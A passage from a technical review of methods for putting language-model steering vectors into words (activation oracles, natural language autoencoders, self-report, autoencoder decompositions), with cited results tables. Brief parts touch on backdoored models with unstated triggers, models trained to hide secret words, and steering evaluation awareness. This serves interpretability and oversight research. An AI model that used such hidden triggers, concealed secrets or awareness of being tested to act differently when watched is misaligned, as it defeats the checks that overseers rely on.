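None of these patterns identifies information that can't be put into words, which could look just like information that is absent. Telling them apart would require a separate test of whether the activation contains the information. As a possible example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to state its trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They don't know whether an NLA could report such a trigger, and call the concern speculative.

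### What a reader of the text alone could say

A description can also be true without coming from the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared two verbalizers with the same model given only the input text. Patchscopes gives a single activation to an ordinary model untrained for the task. LIT, an earlier relative of activation oracles, receives activations from every token. The questions were about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text.

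| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| All activations (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| Only the text | 64% | 68% |

Neither verbalizer did better on average than the model that had read the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the text from the activations, and had a model answer the questions using the recovered text. This method matched LIT on most questions when it used activations from every token. A verbalizer could therefore score well by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

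To test this, they taught target models facts about invented people and asked the verbalizers about those people. When a person's attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with the name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers then matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target model had learned.

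They also tried the reverse, teaching the facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. LIT then gave the right favourite food 45% of the time. Since the activations came from a model that had never learned anything about these people, LIT's correct answers must have come from its own training.

Better-trained oracles do extract some information from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test and found that training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% on open models, while an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The prompt contained only the person's name, so the oracles could not have improved by recovering the prompt's text. Most answers were still wrong, even though the target models could answer over 80% of such questions when asked openly.

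A bare steering vector has no source text to recover, but a correct description of it may still come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. An oracle might recognise an "evil" vector and then add threats and cruel jokes to its description because it associates them with villains, whether or not this vector produces them. When the vector has been added to an ordinary activation, the verbalizer may also recover source text from that activation. Anything it would have written about the same activation without the vector is then no evidence about the vector.

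### Whether an oracle can signal that it is guessing

False descriptions would do less harm if we knew which ones to distrust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested several confidence measures on four oracles. Each oracle had to name a secret word that a target model had learned to hint at but never say. The test used 20 possible words and 6,000 trials per oracle for each measure.

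The simplest measure is to ask the oracle how confident it is from 0 to 100. Another is to ask the original question 20 times, with some randomness in the replies, and count how often the most common answer appears. The table shows how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

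| Oracle | Right when answering freely | Right when choosing from the 20 words | Separation by stated confidence | Separation by agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In one example, the Qwen oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, but its repeated answers agreed 75% of the time for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

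Torrielli and colleagues describe the oracles as steered models, because the activation they read is added to their own activations. They tested whether this would disrupt methods that work on ordinary language models, and found that it made little difference. They didn't steer the target models, so we don't know how well agreement works when an oracle describes a steering vector.

We also can't tell from agreement whether a verbalizer knows the answer or is repeating a habitual guess. A verbalizer with a habitual guess, like Qwen3-235B's "apple", would give the same wrong answer nearly every time. We would notice only if we tried other vectors and got that answer again.

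The gap between free answers and choices from a list matters more for the question of ineffability. Most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", often taken from the question itself. In trials where none of the 20 repeated answers named the right word, the oracle still chose it from the list about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. So an oracle can have information about an easily named word even after failing 20 times to say it. With an unknown steering vector there is no ready-made list, but a researcher can offer several candidate descriptions and see which one the oracle chooses.

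### What a wrong description is evidence of

We can learn almost nothing about a vector from how fluently a verbalizer describes it. A verbalizer that always answers will write fluent text whether the vector's effect is simple or impossible to put into words, and it will probably do the same for a random vector with no stable effect.

A false description from a trained verbalizer is little evidence that a vector is ineffable, because verbalizers also make false claims about things that are easy to describe. Most claims in the released NLAs' descriptions of ordinary text fail a fact-check. Lek and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly concerned someone's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

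A wrong description can still contain clues. If a verbalizer repeatedly makes the same false claim about one vector but not about others, something about that vector affected what it wrote. This counts against the explanation that the verbalizer received nothing it could read. The claim may also be close to the truth, as the wrong Korean chronicle was. A researcher could collect such claims, derive broader or neighbouring descriptions from them, and test each by plug-in evaluation. If one reproduces the steered behaviour, the target was describable and the verbalizer had come close to describing it.

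## When the activations are unlike anything the verbalizer can read

A verbalizer may also fail because a steering vector gives it an input unlike anything it normally processes. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution, but the term covers three different problems:

- The vector disturbs the steered model so much that it can't write coherent text. This affects self-reports, because the model that has to describe the vector is also the one that carries it.
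- A separate verbalizer receives a steered activation unlike those in its training data. This can happen even while the steered model is writing normally.
- A separate verbalizer receives the bare steering vector. This is usually a difference between activations, and most verbalizers have only learned to read whole activations.

It matters which problem is present, because the remedies conflict. Reducing the steering strength may make the steered model coherent again, but it also makes the vector a smaller part of the activation that a separate verbalizer reads. Changing the strength of a bare vector has no effect, because activation oracles and NLAs rescale their input to a fixed length.

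### How much of a steered activation is the vector

Suppose an activation h has length m, and v is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Steering at strength α gives h + αmv, which has length m√(1 + α²). A verbalizer that rescales its input sees only the direction of this sum. The vector's share of the direction, meaning the cosine of the angle between v and the steered activation, is

α / √(1 + α²)

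and the original activation's share is 1 / √(1 + α²). If v has a cosine of c with h instead of being at right angles to it, the vector's share is (α + c) / √(1 + 2αc + α²).

We can also measure how unusual the steered activation is. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) use activation shift, which is the squared distance between the old and new activations after rescaling, divided by the average squared distance σ² of ordinary activations from their mean. A shift of 1 is about as large as the normal variation between prompts. For a vector at right angles to the activation, the shift is 2(1 − 1/√(1 + α²)) / σ². The table uses a made-up value of 0.5 for σ².

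| Strength α | Vector's share | Original activation's share | Activation shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.21 |

At strength 0.1, the vector accounts for only 1% of the activation's squared length, so an NLA could leave it out of the description and still reconstruct the activation almost as well. At strength 2, the vector makes up most of the verbalizer's input, but the activation has moved further than the usual distance between activations from different prompts. A failure at either strength is therefore weak evidence about the vector. As the strength increases further, the activation's direction approaches that of v, so a bare vector is the limit of very strong steering.

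This calculation holds only at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Later layers may amplify the vector, weaken it or turn it into something else, so anyone who reads from a later layer should measure the shares there.

There is no particular shift in activations at which NLAs stop working. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether NLAs made for the original models could still reconstruct activations after the models had learned to hide a secret word. The table shows medians and averages over 20 secret words, for prompts that asked about the word.

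| Model | Activation shift | Change in FVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 |

Llama's activations shifted the most, but its NLA also lost more FVE than the other models' NLAs did for the same shift. Fine-tuning caused these shifts, and a steering vector of the same size might lower FVE by a larger or smaller amount.

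### When the steered model stops making sense

Models differ in how much steering they tolerate before their output breaks down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) steered four models with a vector for whether a prompt looks like a test or like real use. Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some layers starting at a strength of 0.8 times the average activation norm, while Qwen3-8B and two Olmo 3 models showed no breakdown at any strength up to 1 times the norm.

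Even these strengths aren't perfectly comparable. The average norm included padding, the filler tokens that make all prompts in a batch equally long, so it depended partly on prompt length. Bazzani and Mossing used the median norm, which is less sensitive to a few unusually large activations.

Vogels and colleagues try to keep the steered activation within range by computing a new strength at each layer and token. They first record activations from prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour and from prompts on which it doesn't, and keep only the main directions in which the combined set varies. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance D from the average activation for the target behaviour, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the activations for that behaviour vary little. The strength is the largest α for which

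D(h + αv) ≤ d

where d is the distance within which 95% of the activations for the target behaviour lie. D² is a quadratic function of α, so they can solve for α exactly. If no strength brings the activation within this distance, they use the one that brings it closest.

This method was compared with MERA, an earlier method that sets the steering strength using a threshold, calibrated here on a dataset of text messages. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, so lower values mean more natural text.

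| Test | Average strength, in-range method | Perplexity | Average strength, MERA | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | 0.21 | 6.06 | 0.27 | 6.11 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 0.33 | 3.98 | 0.28 | 3.92 |
| Refusal | 0.12 | 7.85 | 0.28 | 18.10 |

In the refusal test, one MERA reply soon broke down into fragments such as "amphe" and "here". Vogels and colleagues attribute such collapses to excessive strength. This fits the refusal test, but MERA used almost the same average strength in the other two tests without any collapse. Differences in vector length may explain this.

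An activation that passes this test could still be unlike those a verbalizer was trained on. The main directions cover only 40% of the variance, and a verbalizer also receives the components that account for the other 60%. The test also compares the activation with those for one behaviour, not with the verbalizer's training data.

A steered model can also behave abnormally without writing gibberish. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. Steering towards honesty left the length stable.

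The same paper measures how improbable a steered reply is to the unsteered model when that model is given a system prompt for the desired behaviour. Without the prompt, the measure would penalise steering that works, since even a fluent German reply to an English question is improbable. Nobody can write the right prompt for a vector they cannot describe, so a high score could mean either that the text is broken or that the vector has a strong, coherent effect.

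### Trying several strengths

For a self-report, the vector must be strong enough for the model to detect but weak enough that the model can still write about it. A separate verbalizer needs the vector to make up enough of the activation while leaving the activation readable. These two ranges of strength don't have to overlap, and neither has to include the strength that works best for steering.

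Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs by steering Qwen3-8B while it read 48 random web documents. They added each of their 58 concept vectors at every position in layer 12, let the later layers process the result, and had the NLA describe the activations. A judge decided whether each description was noticeably about the concept, counting synonyms and close variants. Most of their scores come from strength 1, where a vector at right angles to the activation would have a share of 0.71 at layer 12. The best layer for steering may not be the best for reading the vector.

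They also varied the strength when they compared ways of reading the activations. This is better than testing a single strength, because a verbalizer that looks worse at strength 1 might only need a stronger vector. They used the same judge to screen out the xylophone vector. Describing that vector as being about xylophones would have been wrong about its effect at any strength.

Trying many strengths makes it easier to succeed by luck. Suppose a verbalizer has a 2% chance of mentioning the right concept by accident at each strength. If a researcher tries 14 strengths and counts the vector as described when any of them succeeds, the chance of an accidental success is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%, assuming the attempts are independent.

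*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) avoids a similar problem when choosing a strength for steering. It tried 14 strengths from 0.4 to 100 on 16 neutral text openings, and had a judge score how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was. It combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero, so a continuation had to be fluent and express the concept to score well. It divided the openings into five groups, chose the best strength on four and measured the result on the fifth, repeating this for each group. A researcher could choose the strength for a verbalizer in the same way, using one set of texts to pick it and another to test the description.

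Averaging activations over many positions might increase the vector's share of the activation without increasing the steering strength. If the vector is present at every position, the average keeps all of it, while the parts specific to each token partly cancel. Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar effect when their NLA revealed that a model had made up a fact. It did so more often as they averaged over more of the invented passage, until the average began to include text outside it. But averaging made a secret word harder to read, because the NLA mostly found it at a single position. They didn't test averaging on a vector present at every position, since their experiment with steering and averaging added the vector only at the first.

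### Reading from a different layer

Researchers usually train a verbalizer on a single layer, so activations from any other layer are off-distribution for it, though it may still be able to read them. Bazzani and Mossing's layer-24 NLA named injected concepts more reliably from earlier layers. Earlier layers also worked better with six models that had learned to hide words such as "snow" and "moon". The gain from reading a layer where the concept was clearer apparently outweighed the loss from using an unfamiliar one.

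A hobbyist who reproduced the NLA method tested this by training an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, then using it to describe and reconstruct activations from all 28 layers for 2,000 texts. One baseline reconstructed each activation from a description of random noise, and the other used the description of a different text. The second is more demanding, because an NLA could beat the first just by learning what a layer's activations generally look like.

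The NLA scored well above both baselines from layer 10 to layer 25. In this range, the right activation was among the reconstruction's ten closest matches out of 500 more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. At the first two layers and the last one, the NLA did not score significantly better than the baseline that used the description of a different text.

Rescaling the activations to the typical length at layer 20 made almost no difference. The hobbyist concluded that the activations' direction, not their length, was the problem at distant layers. However, Anthropic's NLAs already rescale every input. If the replication did too, rescaling them beforehand couldn't have changed anything.

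The low scores at distant layers also don't show that the descriptions were bad. The reconstructor had learned to produce layer-20 activations, so even a perfect description of a layer-1 activation might lead it to produce the corresponding layer-20 activation, which would match the original poorly. Checking whether the description names a known concept, as Bazzani and Mossing did, avoids this problem.

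They also trained an NLA that receives activations from layers 8 to 35 at once, and it was better at naming concepts injected at layer 12. They call this unsurprising, because it could read the layer where they had added the vector. Still, the result is a good reason to use such an NLA when testing an unknown vector, or at least to try several layers before concluding that the vector can't be described.

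### Reading a bare vector

All of a model's activations share a large component, and subtracting one activation from another removes it. If, for illustration, this component makes up half of a typical activation's squared length, the activation has a cosine of about 0.71 with the average activation, while a difference between two activations has a cosine of about 0. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore expect differences to be off-distribution for NLAs.

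The first experiment tested whether NLAs can read combinations of activations, using analogies such as king − man + woman, which should give "queen". Descriptions from the released NLAs for four models included the target word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The target still appeared in 77–82% of descriptions when the activation for the third word ("woman" here) never evoked the target by itself. But these combinations add two activations and subtract one, so one full copy of the shared component remains. The experiment is therefore good evidence that NLAs can read a vector added to an activation, but doesn't test bare differences.

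In their experiments with secret words, they ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same prompt, which was unrelated to the secret word, and had the NLA describe the difference between the two models' activations at one position. For most of the models, at least one description named the right word, but few of the individual descriptions did. On seven words kept for testing, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the right one in 9.2% of descriptions, averaged over all positions.

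Further training raised the rate at which this NLA named the test words to 35.8%. The training data included differences from models with other secret words, and the NLA was rewarded for naming those words. It mentioned the wrong secret words in mostly under 2% of descriptions, so it hadn't simply learned to mention more nouns. The same method raised the rate for Gemma-3-12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The test words included "snow" and "flag", which are easy to say, so the earlier failures on Qwen came largely from the NLA.

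The NLAs also described differences as if they were ordinary text. For a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, one description began with "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned finance only as part of the article's structure. An agent tasked with inferring the purpose of the fine-tuning mistook such recurring labels for the main finding. Its conclusions from NLA descriptions scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 over three fine-tuned models, compared with 3.18 from activation oracles and 1.80 when the agent could only question the models.

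Bare steering vectors seem easier for NLAs than these fine-tuning differences. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested 334 difference-of-means concept vectors and 119 vectors trained to produce particular behaviours in Qwen3.6-27B. A judge read eight texts about each vector and chose its concept from ten candidates.

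They also introduced a verbalizer that gives examples instead of descriptions. It generates text meant to make the model's own activations point in the vector's direction, and a researcher can check whether the text does this by running the model on it.

| What the judge read | Difference-of-means vectors | Trained vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Texts written to activate the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
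| Replies from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Texts from an untrained verbalizer | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Texts written for a different vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |

Chance is 10%, so the NLA could clearly read most of these vectors, even though they lack the component that all its training inputs shared. This is strong evidence that a bare vector's unusual form doesn't explain every failure to read one. A bare vector is the extreme case of strong steering, so the result also suggests that very strong steering alone doesn't make an activation unreadable to an NLA at the layer where the researcher adds the vector.

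Choosing from ten concepts is easier than stating one precisely, so the results don't show that the descriptions would pass a stricter test. The correct answer was also the concept the researchers had used to build the vector. For the difference-of-means vectors, the NLA descriptions identified this concept more often than the steered model's replies did, so some of these vectors may contain a concept that the NLA can read but that hardly affects the model's behaviour at the strength used. A description of that concept would be wrong about the target even though it matched how the researchers made the vector.

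The same paper gives an example of an easily named concept, a three-digit code, that its verbalizer couldn't read. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small add-ons that make the model produce certain words after a trigger. Each add-on detects its trigger by measuring how far the activation points in one direction. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway or violins, 69% of the texts the verbalizer wrote for this direction named the topic. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the texts named it. Yet these add-ons responded to 95.3% of new prompts that contained their code and only 0.1% of prompts with other codes, so the direction was useful for recognising the code.

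### Vectors that work only at extreme strength

Some vectors might change a model's behaviour only at strengths where its text is already becoming incoherent. Arguably, such a vector has no effect within the model's normal range, so a verbalizer has nothing to describe. If so, the vector isn't ineffable either, because the argument for ineffability requires a stable effect.

The objection is sound if the vector does nothing at lower strengths, but one sweep isn't enough to establish that. A vector may seem to need extreme strength because the researcher added it at the wrong layer. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards treating prompts as tests, nearly all of the effect came from a narrow band of layers. A researcher who tried only the other layers might have kept increasing the strength until the model broke down.

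Steering in a straight line may also miss an effect that the model can produce normally. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared adding a fixed vector with moving activations along a curve fitted to the model's natural activations. The fixed vector gave next-token predictions far from the intended ones, while the curve kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result in four settings. So if a vector works only at extreme strength, the model may still be able to reach a nearby, describable behaviour by a curved path, though the straight vector itself might do something else.

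If a steering vector only makes the model break down, we can usually describe that effect, for example as "makes the model repeat fragments of words". That description may not be specific to the vector, however, since a random vector of the same length could have the same effect. If it does, the breakdown depends on how far the researcher pushed the activation, and the vector's direction has no effect of its own for a verbalizer to describe.

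## When one vector has several effects

A steering vector that a verbalizer can describe may still have no single name, because it does several things at once. Suppose a vector makes a model answer in German, write shorter sentences and apologise more often. Each effect is easy to name, and a list can describe the combination. But a researcher who expects one word or phrase won't find it, and might wrongly conclude that the effect can't be put into words.

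Vectors can be mixed in three ways. The simplest is to have bundled effects, which all appear on every prompt, as in this example. A vector can also have prompt-dependent effects. For example, it might make replies about work more formal and replies about hobbies more playful, so a list of its effects would be wrong unless it also stated when each one applies. Leftover effects come from how the researcher built the vector, not from the intended behaviour. Akar's German questions may have added one to the German vector.

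### How much of each effect a verbalizer receives

Suppose a vector is the sum of k parts of length 1, all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the sum has length √k, so its cosine with each part is

1 / √k

If each pair of parts has a cosine of c instead of being at right angles, this becomes √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k).

| Number of equal parts | Cosine with each part, if at right angles | Cosine with each part, if c = 0.2 |
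| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A verbalizer that recognises only fairly pure concepts might name one part of a vector made of two equal parts, but none if the vector has ten. If one of two parts is three times as long as the other, their cosines with the full vector are 0.95 and 0.32, and the verbalizer will probably mention only the longer one. An NLA writes a paragraph, so it can name several parts, but it could still omit a part with a cosine of 0.32, which makes up only a tenth of the vector's squared length.

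Increasing the steering strength might help with self-report, though not with a trained verbalizer that reads the bare vector. However, if the vector has ten parts, it would take a strength of about 3.2 to push the model as far along each part as strength 1 would push it along a single concept, and at that strength the model might no longer write coherently.

Self-report prompts also tend to be worded as if there were only one thing to report, such as "an injected thought". A random vector is the most extreme mixture. Its cosine with any given concept is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.016 if d is 4,000. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and only 9 in 100 at that length. This fits with self-report working best for single concepts, though a random vector may also have no stable effect to detect.

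### Steering one behaviour changes many others

The best evidence for bundled effects comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. In three models, they built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as being concise or disclosing uncertainty. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed their intended behaviour. Ong and colleagues steered with each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. They measured a vector's effect on a behaviour by the slope of that behaviour's score against steering strength.

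On average, each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own, depending on the model. The median side effect was 0.20–0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely even within one model. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for taking initiative changed 36 other behaviours, and the one for detecting harmful intent changed 9. A second judge model's scores closely matched the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of fifteen behaviours, so people may not notice some of these effects.

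The counts also exaggerate how much there is to describe, because many of the behaviours overlap. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate replies, explained about 64% of the variance in the effects. Ong and colleagues estimate that the whole table of effects has only 4.6–4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23–26 for shuffled versions. If one pattern explains 64% of the variance, the usual formula gives at most 2.4 dimensions, so they presumably calculated the two figures differently, but both dimension estimates are far below 67. "More elaborate" could therefore replace many items in a list of side effects, but not all, because about half of the significant side effects hardly changed when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

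A vector's other effects are hard to predict from its similarity to known vectors. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, partly because the effects aren't symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while the vector for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When two vectors each affected the other's behaviour, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

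Some vectors that steer towards one behaviour have no effect on a second until training links the two behaviours. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour left the rate of another at 0% at every layer and strength tested. After fine-tuning coupled the two, steering towards the first also produced the second. A list of a vector's effects that is correct for one model may therefore be wrong for a fine-tuned version.

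### The same vector on different prompts

A vector can have different effects on different prompts, and averaging over the prompts can hide this. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual questions from 40 multiple-choice datasets. For behaviours that were easy to steer, the effects on individual questions clustered around one value. For harder ones, the effects often formed two clusters, and sometimes steering made the target answer less likely throughout one cluster. Tan and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be hard to steer because the model represents it as several separate behaviours.

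Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 such datasets. Steering moved the model away from the target answer on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

These backward shifts don't prove that a vector is mixed. A vector that only changes the model's preferences at random would also move about half of the questions backwards, so the datasets near 50% may have vectors with no stable effect. The two clusters that Tan and colleagues found are better evidence, since random changes around one value would usually form a single cluster. But multiple-choice questions measure only how much the model prefers one answer to the other, so they can't show whether the vector had some other effect, perhaps an easily described one, on the questions that moved backwards.

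The examples used to build a vector can give some warning. Each pair of contrasting examples gives a difference Δ, and the vector v is the average of these differences. If they all have the same length, their average cosine with the vector is

‖v‖ / ‖Δ‖

When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel and leave a short vector. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that the differences were about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable. These ratios correspond to average cosines between the differences and the vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The cosines would be the same if the vector were the sum of four, or more than sixteen, equally long parts at right angles to each other. These counts don't measure how many behaviours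 a dataset contains, because each difference also includes irrelevant changes, such as a switch from answer A to answer B. The results come from one model, and they show that agreement among the differences correlates with reliable steering but don't establish that one causes the other.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what such measures detect by creating artificial activations with a known true direction and adding other features as noise. Their signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction, and the average cosine correlated almost as strongly. A low value on either measure therefore suggests that the vector may point partly at something else. In real models, an estimate of how many dimensions the differences occupy predicted steerability poorly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39, so differences that vary in many ways can still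 have a useful average.

If the direction that produces a behaviour depends on the prompt, no fixed vector will work best for every prompt. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) groups activations into clusters and adapts the change to each input. This worked better than adding one fixed vector on both language and image tasks. *IDEEA* (2026) also matches clusters of activations with and without the concept, then picks one of the resulting directions for each input.

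Making the examples more uniform doesn't always help, though. In one case, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) removed the outliers from five pairs of prompts, and the new vector steered more strongly and kept the text more coherent. For the same concept on Gemma 3 27B, removing the outliers made steering worse, apparently because they had added useful variety.

### Effects left over from construction

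Tan and colleagues randomised which answer letter went with the target behaviour, so that their vectors wouldn't just encode "A" or "B". But a vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, still worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a vector for another behaviour worked better when the target answer was A. The description "prefers corrigible answers" would cover the corrigibility vector's intended effect but not its dependence on the letter.

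A vector also depends on where in the text the researcher reads the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared several options on three models, with targets such as mentioning coffee or using lots of emoji. Steering succeeded 48% of the time on average with vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, but 20% of the time with vectors averaged over answers that displayed it.

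Ye and colleagues conclude that the best place to read activations is just before the model starts the behaviour. Activations there also contain information about the chat format, the user's question and how text generally continues. To remove this information, they subtracted the activations for a prompt that had the same ending but didn't ask for the behaviour, and steering became more stable. If a verbalizer describes an uncorrected vector as about a question-and-answer format, it may be correctly describing part of what the vector contains.

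A vector's effects can depend on how it was constructed. In Braun's thesis, vectors built from the same questions with seven different prompt formats had cosines with one another of 0.07 to 0.86. They worked about equally well on average, but for some pairs of formats, one vector tended to work well on the questions where the other worked badly. Two verbalizers could therefore describe two "honesty" vectors differently and both be right.

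The way a vector is built can also give it much broader effects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built vectors from the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on one narrow task. These vectors changed the model's behavior on many unrelated requests. They point out that this difference may include other changes besides the intended one. A description that named only the fine-tuning task would miss most of what such a vector does.

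### One name for several directions

A behaviour that takes many directions to control isn't necessarily hard to describe. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it, with little improvement from adding more. The study covered two models and two kinds of refusal. A single direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Even five weren't enough for refusals of harmless requests, where the model had simply been told to refuse everything.

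The second result is less clear for Qwen2.5-3B, because some interventions with three or more directions also made its replies less coherent. Still, people would describe both behaviours as refusing, although their geometry is so different. The number of directions a behaviour needs is therefore a poor guide to how many words are needed to describe it. If a verbalizer receives only one of these directions, it may give a puzzling description of a fragment, even though the whole behaviour has a simple name.

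### Splitting a vector into parts

If a vector is mixed, the obvious remedy is to split it and describe each part. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large set, many of which people can name. For an activation a, it computes the strength of each feature as

f = σ(Wa + b)

where W and b are learned, and σ sets negative values to zero. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, applied an existing autoencoder to a corrigibility vector for Gemma-2-2B. They also gave it a vector of zeros, which contains nothing to decompose. The table shows four features that were among the five strongest for both.

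| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so Wa is small and the result depends almost entirely on b, the autoencoder's offsets. A researcher who looked up these features would be interpreting the offsets instead of the vector.

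Scaling the vector up doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a large component that points away from feature 4888, and the autoencoder has learned a large positive offset to cancel it. The steering vector lacks this component, so nothing cancels the offset.

The autoencoder also can't represent a push away from a feature. Of the features that were active on either set of examples, 51.2% were more active on the examples without corrigibility, so many of them should have negative strengths in the vector. The autoencoder sets these strengths to zero and can give misleading positive strengths to other features instead. For example, feature 14004 was active mainly on the examples without corrigibility, and it has a cosine of −0.82 with feature 3517. Pushing away from 14004 therefore looks like pushing towards 3517, which was rarely active on either set.

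Mayne and colleagues proposed decomposing the activations for each set separately and then subtracting the results. The autoencoder would then receive only ordinary activations, and the differences could be negative. But the differences would include errors from both decompositions.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead trains a small autoencoder directly on differences between activations. It matches each activation from texts that show the behaviour to a similar one from texts that don't, subtracts them, and learns 16 features from the differences. The autoencoder's inputs are therefore no longer off-distribution, and it can learn a push away from something as a separate feature.

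One of the vectors came from contrasting answers about medical research with answers to general instructions. A judge read steered replies to 128 instructions and named the most prominent new concept in each. The concepts named for the whole vector included immune signalling, scientific studies and the fuel consumption of cars in heavy traffic, while those for one of its parts were nearly all about medical treatment. Across two models and two layers, the average similarity between the named concepts was 0.14–0.21 for the whole vectors and 0.33–0.46 for the parts. So a vector whose effect seems to change from prompt to prompt can have parts whose effects are named fairly consistently.

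A whole vector can be easier to name than its parts. In one setting, a vector built from unsafe and safe answers was narrowly about cyberattacks, and its concepts were more consistent (0.50) than those of its parts (0.44).

There is also no single correct list of parts. When the same paper replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the parts were about as consistent but had different meanings. In one case, this method found only one usable part, about the word "online", while the autoencoder had found four on other subjects. An autoencoder with more features also gave a longer and more detailed list. We therefore can't use a decomposition to count a vector's effects.

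The choice of tool can change how a vector is interpreted, even when the vector isn't split differently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applied both an autoencoder and the logit lens to the extra vector that helped Gemma report injected concepts. The logit lens showed a general tendency to say yes, but the two methods highlighted partly different aspects of the vector.

A more serious problem for our question is that *Disentangling Steering Vectors* discards parts that seem irrelevant to the data, duplicate another part or don't behave as their description predicts. It kept between two and seven of the 16 parts in each setting. A part that can't be described would probably fail the last test, so good descriptions of the remaining parts don't show that the whole vector can be described.

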